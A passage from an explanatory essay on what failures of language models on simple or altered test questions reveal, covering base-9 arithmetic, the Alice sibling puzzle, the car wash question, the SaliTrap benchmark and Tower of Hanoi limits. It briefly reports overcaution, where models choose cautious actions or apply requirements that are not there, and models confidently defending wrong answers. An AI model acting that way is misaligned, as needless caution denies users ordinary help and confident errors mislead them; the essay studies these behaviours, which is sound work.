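| Working out what a program returns (counting list items from 0, then from 1) | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET (one matching rule inverted) | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Drawing conclusions from premises (premises rewritten to be false) | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

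The chess result is probably the most damaging. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4 scored barely more than that, although it could always say where the knights and bishops started. But it kept most of its ability on the logic task. Wu and colleagues think that a model can both reason and recite. They found that GPT-4's scores under the usual and changed rules tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that it used some of the same skill in both.

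When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's base-9 score rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. They stress that a gap remained, since it scored 99.9% in base 10 with the same number of examples. But 16 examples are very few to learn addition from, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed. The original 23.4% accurately reflects how it did when simply asked, but understates what it could do.

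Wu and colleagues did not test people. They suppose that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time. This is plausible, but an adult who has never heard of base 9 might do badly on the first fifty sums.

### Is the base effect still there?

The number base no longer affects how well some models solve short problems. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, solved every problem whatever the base.

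Smaller models still have trouble with longer calculations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight publicly downloadable reasoning models, most of them released in 2025. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10, with 50 problems of each kind and 32 attempts per problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but on average 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts.

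These two results differ in the operation as well as the base, so the fair comparison is with base-10 multiplication, where the unsolved share was lower than 40%. The base seems to matter, though less than the contrast with addition suggests. The length of the numbers matters a great deal. One model with 7 billion parameters left 6% of the three-digit base-7 multiplications unsolved and 74% of the four-digit ones. Liu and colleagues cut off each answer at 10,240 tokens, which may have ended some long multiplications early.

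Familiar associations can still interfere with a simple task. In *Semantic Deception* (2025), models had to add numbers while the surrounding wording gave more misleading cues at each level. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, was half as likely to get the sum right at the fourth level as at the first. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek's ordinary model, so training a model to reason did not reliably remove the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that when questions relied on contrary-to-fact rules, scores fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. Both models are small, so their scores are a poor guide to how the largest ones perform.

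### Shuffled alphabets

In a dispute over analogies, two groups accepted the results of a changed-rule test but disagreed about what the results meant. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy puzzle. Some puzzles used strings of letters, asking, for example, what *i j k l* should change to if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*. Most people answer *i j k m*, moving the last letter forward by one.

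Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, which they printed in the question. People did nearly as well as with the ordinary alphabet, while the models did considerably worse. This result is stronger than Wu and colleagues' in one respect, because the human scores show that shuffling the alphabet doesn't make the puzzle much harder for someone who understands it. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill at analogy was less general than people's.

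Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled puzzles also tested counting, because the solver has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar alphabet to find the next letter. Language models were known to be bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, which could do the counting, it solved the shuffled puzzles about as well as people did and usually explained the rule sensibly.

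Both sides have a point, and which one is right depends on the claim under test. GPT-4's success with code is good evidence that it could recognise that the last letter moves forward, but without tools it could not solve analogies as flexibly as a person. When designing matched pairs, an alteration that is trivial for people may still require a second skill that the model lacks, so a human baseline confirms that the pair is matched for people but not for the model.

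### Alice's brother and Oliver's kiwis

A template is a question with blanks that the tester fills with different names or numbers to make variants of the same problem. The best known is from *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024): "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters." The question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

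Nezhurina and colleagues chose four pairs of numbers and asked each model the question at least 30 times for every combination of numbers and prompt style. Most models answered correctly less than 20% of the time, and many never did. Only four exceeded 30%, with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus well ahead. On a harder family puzzle of the same sort, those two dropped to almost zero. The models often gave confident explanations for the wrong number and repeated it when asked to check.

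The numbers were chosen carefully, because a model that just combines them might be right by accident. In the version with one brother and four sisters, adding them gives 5, which is also the correct answer, M + 1. In the other three versions, no single sum, difference, product or quotient gives the correct answer. Nezhurina and colleagues also read the models' working and found that some of the weaker models' rare correct answers came from several mistakes that cancelled out.

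The most informative result is that success rates varied strongly from one pair of numbers to another. Someone who has noticed that Alice is her brother's sister can add one to two as easily as to six, so the versions are about as closely matched as questions can be. A model whose score depends heavily on which numbers appear is probably not applying that insight each time.

The low scores alone are harder to interpret. Nezhurina and colleagues contrast them with high scores on standard examinations, but an examination differs from a riddle about siblings in many ways. A better control would describe the same family and ask how many girls are in it. The format, the arithmetic and the answer, M + 1, would be the same, but the solver wouldn't have to take the brother's point of view. A model that passed this and failed the original would have a much more specific problem. Nezhurina and colleagues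 also say that the puzzle is easy for adults, but they didn't test any. They are very likely right, though some adults would surely answer M.

The Alice puzzle came from a search for something even simpler than maths-competition problems for children aged seven to ten. Its designers expected most models to cope with it, and were surprised when the first version they tried caused so much trouble. The result shows that models of early 2024 could fail badly on an easy-looking question, but it doesn't show how many such questions they would have failed. It would also be wrong to quote it as a description of the models in use in 2026.

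*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns 100 problems from a popular set of school maths questions into templates and generates 50 versions of each. The strongest models' scores hardly changed. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original problems and the new versions. Some smaller models scored several points lower on the new versions, which may be because they had seen the originals in training. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because a model with a true accuracy of 95% will typically score about two points above or below that on 100 questions by chance.

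The drop was much larger when Mirzadeh and colleagues inserted a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted them. GPT-4o's accuracy on these problems fell to about 63%, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell to about 77%.

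These failures may not be failures of arithmetic or even of reasoning. Every number in a school problem usually has a purpose, so a pupil who subtracts the five may be guessing what the teacher wanted. We can't say how much of the drop is peculiar to language models until people take the same test. Varying the names and numbers gives a cleaner comparison, and doing so already had almost no effect on the best models of 2024.

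### How to get a score of zero

These designs control what is in a question but not which questions the tester publishes, and that choice can change the result more than anything else.

Suppose a model answers 98% of 5,000 candidate questions correctly. The tester discards those 4,900 questions and publishes the other 100 as a test. The model scores 0% on this test, and all of its 100 answers are wrong. Someone who sees only the test cannot tell this model from one that would have failed all 5,000 questions.

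Marcus and Davis similarly kept only the stories that AI Dungeon had handled badly, and they said so. Anyone who posts only a chatbot's funniest wrong answer makes the same selection without counting the other answers.

A test made up only of questions that a model failed can't fairly compare that model with people. Suppose the model and a person each get 98% of the original 5,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person will get about 98 of the model's 100 failed questions right, so the published result will be about 98% for humans and 0% for the model, although the two are equally good. If the tester had kept the questions that the person failed instead, the scores would be reversed. The same thing happens when two models take a test that the tester filtered using only one of them.

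Asking the selected questions again shows how much of the zero came from bad luck. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly on any one attempt. The question enters the test with probability $1 - p_i$, so on a second run the model's expected score is about

$$\frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,p_i}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

If the model has a 2% chance of slipping on every question, then $p_i$ is 0.98 throughout and the second score is 98%, because all hundred failures were accidents. If the model instead always gets the same 100 questions wrong and the other 4,900 right, the second score is 0%, because all hundred failures were real weaknesses. The two models have the same overall accuracy and the same score on the first run. A second score of 40% would mean that some of the failures were accidents, and a few more runs would show which.

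A test made up of questions selected because the model failed them is still useful. One reproducible failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake, and a hundred failures may have something in common. If 80 of them involve irrelevant numbers, for example, the tester can write new questions with irrelevant numbers and keep all of them, whether or not the model passes. The score on the new set then estimates how often the model fails on questions of that kind. Before using the failures in either way, the tester should check the selected questions by hand, because a correct answer looks like a failure when the answer key is wrong, and selection therefore also picks out questions with faulty keys.

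### People, repeated runs and unfiltered samples

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) made the fullest comparison with humans in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. They gave seven models and 400 people short texts made of common words, each with a simple question. In one text, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary. The question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, and the correct answer is yes. They asked each question several times, and ran one version that required a one-word answer and another that allowed any length.

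The people were mostly right and hardly ever changed their answers. The models as a group did no better than chance, though ChatGPT-4 got 83% right and Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%. The others did no better than guessing. Models did worse when they could answer at length, but this made no difference to people. Without the human scores, one could suspect that the questions were confusing. Some were slightly confusing. If Donna was kissed by Molly, one could argue that Molly was kissed too, and Dentella and colleagues mention this as a reason why people didn't all score 100%.

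Their comparison of the best model with the best people is less convincing. They argue that even the best model falls short of the best people, because 51 of the 400 people made no mistakes and ChatGPT-4 made some. That is true, but the other 349 people also made at least one mistake, and the number of them who scored below 83% would be more useful.

An accuracy of 50% could come from flipping a coin or from a rule that works for half of the questions, and only the rule would be worth investigating. Asking each question three times helps to distinguish the two. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would give the same answer all three times on a quarter of the questions. Google's Bard, the least consistent of the seven models, did so on 66%, and Falcon on 83%. So the models were not just guessing, even when their accuracy was no better than chance, and they must have been getting many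 questions wrong in the same way each time.

Liu and colleagues' arithmetic tests show that a low score on the first attempt can conceal very different abilities. Their smallest model solved only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt, but it solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. Guessing can't explain this, because a sum of that size has hundreds of possible answers. The same model solved no base-7 multiplications of seven digits or more, even with 32 attempts at each.

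A larger model solved 14% of six-digit base-7 multiplications on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. With a 14% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved more than 99% of them within 32, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others. One success in 32 attempts is far from reliable, but the results show that the model could solve most of the problems at least some of the time. They also show which problems are worth examining more closely.

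Of these measures, only an unfiltered sample shows how common the failures are, and it doesn't have to be large. If the tester with 5,000 candidate questions had drawn 500 at random and kept them all, the model would have failed about ten. The measured accuracy would have been within roughly 1.2 percentage points of 98% in 19 such samples out of 20.

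## Is the knowledge missing when a current model fails a simple question?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk. This mistake is harder to excuse than errors in base-9 arithmetic, because the question has no unfamiliar rules. The car has to be at the car wash, and it is hard to believe that a model that can write software doesn't know this.

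Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper asked 53 models the question with no other instructions and made each one choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 models chose to drive. In ten more runs of each model, five models were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never.

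Some of the early successes were flukes. Perplexity's Sonar had recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. GLM-4.7 failed its single early run, then answered correctly in six of the ten later runs.

Wunderlich writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Ten failures per model can't establish that, because a model with a 20% chance of saying "drive" would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. A different prompt might also change its chances.

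### How easy is the question for people?

Wunderlich's page says that any human instinctively knows the answer. To check, Opper had Rapidata, a human-feedback platform, give 10,000 people the same question and two choices. Only 71.5% said "drive".

Some of the others probably tapped a button without reading. But if everyone who read the question got it right and the rest chose at random, 57% of participants must have chosen at random, which seems too many. A fair number most likely read the question, noticed the short distance and chose to walk. They presumably know how a car wash works, and would see the mistake if someone pointed it out. So the question is not trivial for people answering quickly, even though the answer is obvious once explained. Since people who have the knowledge fail too, a model's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

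Wunderlich notes that GPT-5, which was right in seven of ten runs, was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5's answer changed from run to run, whereas each person answered only once. The 71.5% of people who answered correctly might always do so, and the rest might never. Ten runs are also too few for a precise comparison, as GPT-5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

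### Three explanations for "walk"

A model that recommends walking might not know that the car has to be there. It might know this but fail to retrieve it when a question mentions a short distance. Or it might retrieve the fact, and even state it, but not act on it. These hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | If asked directly whether the car must be there | If told to consider what the task requires | Working in a failed answer |
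|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | Wrong or guessing | Little improvement | Doesn't mention the requirement |
| Knowledge not retrieved | Right | Large improvement | Doesn't mention the requirement |
| Knowledge retrieved but not acted on | Right | Little improvement | Mentions it, then recommends walking |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a requirement can influence a model's answer without appearing in its written working.

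In some of Opper's transcripts, the model clearly retrieved the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", and then chose to walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. More often, the wrong answers covered only distance, fuel and the environment, which fits either of the other two hypotheses.

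In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested eight models on 100 short puzzles, including five of the car-wash type, on which the models averaged 40%. Tang argues that the models know a car must be present to be washed but fail to activate that knowledge. The test has no direct question about this, so it can't show whether the models failed to activate the knowledge or lacked it. The scores are also uncertain, because Tang describes ten runs per question but reports a total of 300 responses per model, which would be three runs, and several of the published percentages only make sense with three. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised their overall scores by only about three percentage points.

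### From 0% to 100% on one model

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) varied the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model had failed all ten of Opper's runs. Jo changed the distance to the car wash to 100 metres and asked the question 20 times under each of six conditions.

| System prompt | Answered "drive" |
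|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and a four-step method | 17 of 20 |
| Role, method and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, method, facts and background notes | 20 of 20 |

The four-step method, which comes from job interview advice, makes the model write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Nothing in it concerns cars, so the 17 correct answers are good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 already had the knowledge it needed. The model had described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three failures. Giving the model facts about the user, including that a Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, helped much less.

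Jo estimates that about a tenth of the failed answers across the experiment acknowledged that the car had to be there and still recommended walking. The rest based their recommendation on the distance or the environment. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have usually failed to retrieve the requirement, and occasionally failed to act on it.

After a wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. In the three conditions without the four-step method, the model corrected itself at least 95% of the time. These corrections are weaker evidence of knowledge than the 17 correct answers. The follow-up question points to the problem, and a model that changed its answer after any objection would also switch to the right one, because there were only two options. Jo acknowledges that "Are you sure?" would have been a fairer challenge.

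The experiment, by the independent researcher Jo, tested only one question on one model. The difference between 0 and 17 out of 20 is far too large to be chance, but the differences between 17, 19 and 20 could be. Jo nevertheless attributes ten percentage points to the user facts and five to the background notes.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tried the role and four-step method on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 20 runs and all 100 runs of a second test. Jo didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without a system prompt, so the newer model may not have needed the method. But when Jo put the method inside the coaching product's prompt, which is more than 60 lines long, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

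Jo blames instructions that encourage the model to state its conclusion first. In a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early "walk" could well make a wrong conclusion more likely. But the long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30–60 words. Jo didn't test the effect of putting the conclusion first separately from these other instructions.

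The runs with the second profile show that an answer can depend only loosely on the stated reason. Of the 20 responses, two mentioned that the car had to be there and recommended driving, five mentioned this requirement without clearly recommending driving, and four recommended driving without mentioning it. Jo's software classified the responses by matching phrases, so it may have misread a few.

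### When the car doesn't need to be there

A model could also say "drive" because it gives that answer for every errand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *The Model Says Walk* with 100 matched pairs, in which a small edit removes an unstated requirement. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp makes the item light enough to carry. In 16 of the pairs, as in the car wash question, the requirement was that some object must be at the destination.

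Ten models answered both versions of 16 paired questions seven times each. In each pair, a requirement applied in one version but not the other. The models chose the action that satisfied the requirement 73% of the time when it applied and 19% of the time when it didn't. A model that knew nothing about the requirement would have had no reason to answer the two versions differently, so the models as a group must have had much of the relevant knowledge. They didn't use it reliably, though. When the requirement applied, GPT-5.4 got 47% right and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got everything right.

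Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered all 100 questions where a requirement applied, but in 19 of the pairs it also chose the cautious action after the edit had removed the requirement. Some of its correct answers may therefore have come from caution. People chose the cautious action in about 10% of their answers to the edited questions, but that figure understates how often people do this, because Li, Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their annotators agreed.

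They also measured how strongly seven openly downloadable models preferred walking as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the models about going to a coffee shop. They scored each preference as

$$s = \ln \frac{P(\text{walk})}{P(\text{drive})}$$

so that a positive score means the model prefers to walk. A model that treated the car as essential would have a negative score at every distance to the car wash. Instead, the scores for the two errands followed roughly the same curve:

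$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is a shift towards driving, which averaged between −2.0 and −10.1 across models. At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B favoured walking to the coffee shop by odds of about 450 to 1 and walking to the car wash by about 11 to 1. The car wash errand raised the odds of driving about 40-fold, but the model still chose to walk. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to choose driving to the car wash at 100 metres, and it had only a weak preference for walking even to get coffee.

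These results suggest that retrieval may be a matter of degree, with the requirement affecting the answer but less than the short distance does. However, some of the shift could come from the word "car" in the car wash question, which may make "drive" more likely whether or not the model has worked out where the car needs to be. Asking about buying a gift card at the car wash would have been a better comparison. The 100 matched pairs largely avoid this problem because the two versions share almost all their words.

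Prompts that told models to reason first barely improved their performance on the pairs. GPT-5.4 made all its errors on required actions in the 16 car-wash-type questions, and none of the four prompts that Li, Zhang and colleagues tried could have raised its score on those from 47% to more than about 50%. This may not contradict Jo's first experiment, because the harness required the choice on the first line. A model that didn't reason before its visible answer therefore had to choose before it could write the list that the prompt asked for. In a separate test with free-form answers and 142 questions covering several kinds of unstated requirement, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share it got right on all ten runs from 72% to 82%. The two tests differ in other ways, including the mix of questions, but the results fit Jo's suggestion that the order of reasoning and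 conclusion matters.

### Sand in a funnel

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a test with 1,145 questions. Each question asks for a plan or a calculation that cannot work, and surrounds the problem with details, including six numbers on average.

| Kind of trap | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying sand in an open funnel |
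| Environmental mismatch | 164 | Navigating by compass in a very strong magnetic field |
| Temporal or physiological violation | 301 | Studying to raise the score of an exam already marked |
| Rule mismatch | 485 | Paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens |

To avoid a trap, a model had to identify what was impossible and refuse to carry out the task. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the most traps (54.8%), followed by GPT-5.5 (45.5%). Eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30%.

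A judge model sorted the failures by whether the answer raised the problem early, late or never. Wu, Xue and colleagues define a "hard fail" as an answer that never raises it, but their percentages exceed 100 unless that figure also includes the answers that raised it late. On that assumption, five of the models divide up as follows:

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed early but carried on | Noticed late | Never noticed |
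|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 14% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% | 22% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27% | 44% | 7% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 16% | 17% | 42% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 24% | 12% | 47% |

Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem about 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 missed it equally often, and their scores differ mainly because GLM-5.1 more often carried on after noticing it. GLM-5.1's most common cause of failure was retrieving the knowledge but not acting on it.

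Carrying on is sometimes reasonable, however. In the supermarket question, a customer wants to buy goods worth 280 yuan with a 30-yuan discount. An assistant could explain that the shop won't take the tokens and then work out that the customer owes 250 yuan in real money. The judge might score this answer as a failure, although it is probably more useful than a refusal.

Wu, Xue and colleagues chose questions that models failed, as Marcus and Davis had done in 2020, and they say that SaliTrap doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Their software rewrote questions that were too easy to see through and kept those that models failed, using four of the 12 tested models to decide. They asked each selected question five more times and kept it only if the usual result matched the original, which should have removed many accidental failures. They collected no human answers. Some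 of the questions, such as whether a compass works in a field of 15,000 gauss, are closer to physics than to common sense.

Within each of the four kinds, models avoided fewer traps on questions with more numbers. Wu, Xue and colleagues conclude that each extra number makes avoidance less likely. But they compared different questions rather than matched pairs, and a question with nine numbers may also be longer or stranger than one with four. Li, Zhang and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison in 19 scenarios, where weakening the misleading cue raised average accuracy from 70% to 84%. This comparison is also flawed, because one of the weak cues puts the car wash two miles away, and many people would drive that far for any errand.

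### Asking again

Wu, Xue and colleagues then tested whether the models already had the missing facts. They took the questions on which four models had noticed the trap early but carried on, and asked them again in three ways. The first added a hint that the premise might be impossible and told the model to assess it before answering. The second revealed that the question was a trap and asked the model to explain what was impossible. The third removed the story and asked only whether a one-sentence statement about the trap was true. The table gives the share of these failures that became successes.

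| Model | Hint | Trap revealed | Statement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 96% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Kimi-K2 | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

Wu, Xue and colleagues conclude from this that the models' knowledge was suppressed rather than absent. But they retested only questions on which the model had already noticed the trap, and so had already shown the knowledge. They didn't retest the questions on which the model's answer never mentioned the trap, which are the ones that could reveal ignorance. For DeepSeek-R1, they retested roughly 180 questions and left out roughly 480 of this second kind.

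The new wordings also give too much away. Once a model is told that a premise is impossible, it only has to say which one and why. The statement on its own may give away even more, since Wu, Xue and colleagues describe it as declaring the impossibility, for example that a slotted spoon cannot hold water. A model that agreed with every statement would pass. Including false statements would have caught this, and repeating the original question unchanged would have shown how many answers improved by chance. In an appendix, Wu, Xue and colleagues caution that comparing responses in this way does not by itself establish a causal claim about internal knowledge. This is much more careful than their main conclusion.

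Their tests of general prompts are better evidence, because they cover all 1,145 questions, including the ones where models had never noticed the trap. The most successful prompt was an instruction to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the basic requirements of the task, and to stop if they didn't. It raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The hard-fail rate dropped from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The prompt supplied no facts about funnels or tokens, so the models must have had the relevant knowledge for many of the questions they originally missed.

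Every question in SaliTrap contains an impossibility, so we can't tell from these gains how much of the improvement was general suspicion. The judge looked for a sound explanation, so a blanket refusal shouldn't have counted as a success, but the same prompt might make models object to tasks that are possible. Asking about carrying the sand in a bucket would test for that. The risk is real, because Li, Zhang and colleagues found that telling DeepSeek-R1 to imagine an important resource was missing made it apply requirements that weren't there 31 percentage points more often, without improving its answers when the requirements were real.

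Even with the best prompt, GLM-5.1 failed about 43% of the questions, although it almost always recognised that an objection was needed. It may have found the right problem but answered without acting on it, or it may have objected to something else. Only the first would be a failure to act on retrieved knowledge.

Together, the experiments make ignorance a poor explanation for the car wash mistake. Sonnet 4.5 could usually answer once it had written down the task, and the matched pairs show that many other models respond to the same kind of requirement. In SaliTrap, models often fail to retrieve knowledge and often fail to act on it, in proportions that vary by model. Models may still lack the knowledge for some of the harder questions, particularly the 207 that all 12 failed, though a few of those may be bad questions.

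### Newer models

Progress since the original car wash test has been uneven. In SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided traps ten percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 four points more often than GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the older DeepSeek-R1 in SaliTrap but better on Li, Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026, so these scores are not a reliable guide to models released later that year.

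The original question is becoming less useful for testing new models. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. But in another poll by Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose to take the car and said people use the "AI car wash test" to catch models that fixate on distance.

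## When does failure show that a model lacks a capability?

Models gave wrong answers at first in the car wash experiments, but the experiments eventually produced good evidence that many of them had the knowledge they needed. Models can fail other tests for different reasons, such as a question that requires a second skill, software that cuts the answer short, or an error in the answer key.

### Asking a model about grammar

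To test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, we could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English. If we had access to its probabilities, we could instead check which sentence it assigns a higher probability, without asking it anything. The sentences differ only in the verb, so a difference in probability can't come from one being longer or having a rarer subject.

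Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these methods on three Flan-T5 models and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 generation. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words (an archer releases an arrow, or an interview), judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best score. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words better when the prompt called it a helpful writing assistant.

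The probability method has part of this advantage on grammar because it always compares two sentences, whereas a yes-or-no answer about one sentence requires a cutoff for acceptable English. Models that scored above chance improved when the prompt showed them both sentences, but reading the probabilities still worked better. Some of the failures must therefore have come from having to answer a question about grammar.

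Hu and Levy conclude that a bad result from a prompt doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned a rule of language. They tried only three styles of prompt and gave no worked examples, though examples might have narrowed the gap between the models' answers to prompts and the probabilities they assign to text. They also left out chat models because OpenAI didn't release the probabilities for them, and OpenAI later restricted access for one of the models they did test. People who test commercial models today often can't get these probabilities and have to rely on prompts.

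Millière and Rathkopf call the skill of answering questions about grammar an auxiliary task demand, because the test requires it but the ability under test doesn't. Their other example comes from Lakretz and colleagues, who found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompt, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The original gap was therefore partly due to people having a better understanding of the task.

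A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats its internal computation before producing a word, with the number of repetitions set by the experimenter. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions, the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks", but after more it ranked "glow sticks", the correct answer, higher. The prompt and the trained network stayed the same.

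Interference is harder to detect. Researchers looked inside small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face and found that they can contain both a general method and a store of memorised answers. The memorised answers can spoil the output until further training removes them. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might not be able to tell such a network from one that had never learned to add.

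### Can a model make a slip?

In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir rejected this way of excusing failures. People often misread a sentence such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", although they know how clauses nest, and with more time they can usually work it out. Katzir argued that extra time doesn't help a language model, because it computes the same probabilities whenever it gets the same text. When he told ChatGPT to think longer about a nested sentence it had failed to interpret, it failed again. He concluded that ChatGPT's behaviour directly reflects its competence.

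The claim about time has not held up. Reasoning models solve many problems that they fail when they have to answer at once, and the glow-stick model needed only more repetitions. Katzir could reply that a model's written working changes its input, so the model is now computing different probabilities. But a student who fails a sum in her head and then does it on paper is also working from new input, and we would normally say she could do the sum all along. Katzir wrote before reasoning models existed, though, and he was arguing the narrower point that language models are poor theories of human language.

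Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence in language lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. This distinction fits their results well. It is less helpful outside grammar, because there is no obvious sentence whose probability would show whether a model can plan a journey.

Other critics have relied on the distinction between competence and performance, which Katzir denied to language models. They grant that a model performs well but say it has captured only patterns of use, not the underlying competence. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that dismissing the models on these grounds may be premature. These critics also tend to apply the distinction only to successes, the bias that Millière and Rathkopf complained of.

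### Fifteen disks

The best-known recent dispute over what failure shows concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

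In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models' scores began to collapse at around seven or eight disks and fell to about zero on larger puzzles. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

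Critics objected that the models didn't have room to answer. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could generate at most about 64,000 tokens, including their working.

| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens available per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2,065 |
| 8 | 255 | 251 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 63 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 16 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2 |

Each move had to consist of three numbers in brackets, so no model could have written the solution for 15 disks within the token limit, however well it understood the puzzle. Even 12 disks may have been too many, because the prompt also required models to include the full list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. Writing the list twice would leave fewer than eight tokens per move. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

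Running out of tokens doesn't explain the failure with eight disks, where there was ample room for all 255 moves. The first illegal move came at about the 40th, and a token limit can leave a list unfinished but wouldn't cause an error that early.

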